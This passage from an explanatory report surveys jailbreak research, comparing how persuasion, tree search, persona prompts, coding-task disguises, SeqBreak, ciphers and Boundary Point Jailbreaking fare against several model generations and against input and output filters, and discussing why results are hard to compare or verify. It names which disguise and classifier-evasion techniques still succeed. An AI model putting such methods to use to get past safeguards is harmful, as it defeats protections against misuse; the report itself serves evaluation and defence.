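Part of Fable 5's apparent resistance came from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. When those replies are excluded, most of the difference in tree-search success disappears (9.7% of attempts with Fable 5 and 12.1% with Fable 5.1), but the gap for persuasion remains large (0.7% and 9.5%). An empty reply still protects against misuse, but the study used only harmful requests, so it does not measure how often Fable 5 also failed to answer harmless ones.

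Franco acknowledges one serious flaw in the comparison. The attacks on Fable 5.1 were written by a newer model than those on Fable 5, and it may simply have been more persuasive. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have done better with every method, yet child-safety requests became harder to jailbreak. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because persuasion gives the attacker only one try and so may depend more on good writing than tree search does. Franco is more certain of the direction of the change than of its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether the attacker accounts for the change.

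Other tests also suggest that newer models are not automatically safer. Adversa AI's pattern-completion attack often worked on GPT-5.4 after failing on GPT-5. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the UK AI Security Institute's Xander Davies reported that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models.

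### Older attacks on older and newer models

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran the same 19 attacks on several generations of models, which helps show which kinds have lost the most effectiveness. They used 100 harmful requests, gave each group of similar attacks a fixed number of attempts per request, and counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. The table shows some of their results, along with the success rate for plain requests repeated the same number of times.

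| Attack | Attempts per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| "Do Anything Now" | 5 | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| Instructions not to refuse | 5 | 92% | 38% | 8% |
| Plain request | 36 | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Translation into other languages | 36 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Request disguised as a coding task | 36 | 100% | 97% | 24% |
| SeqBreak, another disguise | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

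"Do Anything Now" was less effective than using no jailbreak on all three models. The persona once removed models' restrictions, but models now apparently treat it as a sign that something is wrong, as OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seems to have done. Luo and Han attribute this to training against fixed personas.

Techniques that disguise a request held up much better. GPT-4o refused nearly all the plain requests but answered almost every one at least once when it was placed inside a coding task or a similar format. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but SeqBreak worked on 60% of requests. Developers can train a model to recognise a famous character, but the model can't treat coding tasks or structured text as suspicious in themselves, because they are part of ordinary work.

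The study tests only single-message attacks, which excludes Crescendo and the other multi-turn techniques of 2024. Luo and Han also switched off the models' reasoning, and none of the models in this comparison dates from 2026. They had tried the attacks on the most advanced commercial models in a pilot, but so few succeeded that there was little to compare.

Luo and Han then tested whether a company that uses a model could add its own protection. Two free input filters, PromptGuard and WildGuard, reduced the success of five representative attacks by an average of 90% on GPT-5.4-mini and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while blocking 1.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest. A fuller set of filters and reminders, covering both inputs and outputs, reduced success by 100% and 96% but blocked about 8% of the harmless questions. Luo and Han had chosen the attacks for their success on unprotected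 models, so attacks designed to evade these filters would probably do better.

### How useful the answers are

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it also makes the model's answers worse, but Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found in May 2026 that this loss of quality shrinks as models become more capable. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the study, 19 disguised the question with a cipher, which the weaker models often could not decode. The difference between weaker and stronger models was largest for elaborate ciphers. Attacks in ordinary language generally lowered the score of every model above Haiku by less than 10%. Most of the techniques of 2024 use ordinary language, so if one of them works on a capable model, the answer will probably be nearly as good as usual.

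An attack can also make the answer worse by changing the question. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier tests by Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in which many-shot jailbreaking reduced models' accuracy almost not at all, but tree search and iterative refinement could reduce it by more than 90%. Those tests used older models, but they are still a reason for caution about Franco's results, since his judges decided whether an answer was harmful but did not check its accuracy.

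Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on difficult tasks than on simple recall. Across all the models, they reduced scores by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, the average reduction was 40%.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the questions were harmless and had known answers. For each jailbreak, the researchers reported the best result from ten ways of asking. A real attacker would not have the answers and could not tell which way worked best, so the study may understate how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers in practice.

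The study's test with harmful biology questions is also a small retest of known prompts against Anthropic's newest classifier. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it, apparently including a prompt that Pliny published in 2024 and one that uses a many-shot pattern. Some complicated ciphers got through in more than half of attempts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the attack that nearly always got through with little loss of accuracy. It automatically searches for text that keeps a classifier from flagging the question that follows. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks like this out of its leaderboard, though Zhu and colleagues tested models older than Claude Fable 5.

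### Why the numbers are hard to compare

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, while Franco recorded 620 harmful answers from it. Both results can be correct because the tests differed. FAR.AI looked for a single method that worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in an area, used only fixed prompts and covered weapons and cyberattacks. Franco counted individual successes, allowed adaptive attacks and included many subjects that Anthropic's strictest classifiers do not cover. On cyberattacks, tree search succeeded against Fable 5 in only 0.6% of his attempts.

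A stricter judge can change which model looks safer. The next table combines Franco's results for persuasion and tree search under different rules for how many of the five judges had to agree.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 was the easiest to jailbreak under the loosest rule, but under the strictest, Fable 5.1 was three times as easy to jailbreak as Opus 4.8. Much of the strictness came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which labeled only 20% of the answers harmful, while each of the other four judges labeled between 58% and 67% harmful. The finding that Fable 5 was the safest is more secure because it held under every rule.

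The number of attempts matters just as much, as it did for Crescendo. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, based on both single messages and longer conversations. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. In practice, they are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies can ban their accounts.

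Tests also differ in whether they include the company's filters. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developers' own services but runs downloadable models without safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker could do with each, since anyone who downloads a model can leave such filters out. But because the scores compare complete products with models alone, they cannot show which company trained its model better.

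Testers may not always know which safeguards were active. Franco sent requests to Anthropic's models through a hosted service and warns that the study does not represent the system messages, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. The many empty replies could have come from the model or from a filter the service applied, so readers cannot tell which of the two protected Fable 5 or which became weaker in Fable 5.1.

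### Why outsiders can rarely verify a fix

To verify a fix, an outsider would ideally run the same attack, with the same judge and number of attempts, before and after the change. This is seldom possible because companies retire old models and can change a filter at any time without announcing it. Luo and Han point out that a company may also apply stricter filters to accounts it has flagged for repeated violations, so two people who send the same prompt on the same day may be testing different safeguards. A tester's own account could be flagged during the test, and the tester might mistake the stricter filters for a fix.

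Secrecy about attacks and results adds to the difficulty. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 systems for its first jailbreak benchmark but removed their names from the results. It kept the list of attacks secret in the October 2026 version. FAR.AI gives AI companies the full details of its jailbreaks and offers them to governments and established researchers on request, but the public version leaves out what an independent tester would need to repeat the work. There are good reasons to keep working jailbreaks private, including that a developer could block the exact published prompts without fixing anything else.

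Testers who work with a developer can learn more. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that it tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and found that it had stronger protections against helping with weapons than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It also says its findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. This is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but the public has to trust both FAR.AI and the developers, whose cooperation FAR.AI needs to continue such work.

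The most useful public evidence comes from running one fixed set of attacks on several models, as FAR.AI did for Grok 4.3 and 4.5 and MT-JailBench did for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Such a comparison can show that a system became harder or easier to jailbreak, but not whether the developer retrained the model, added a filter or changed something unrelated. It therefore gives little indication of whether the next version will keep the improvement.
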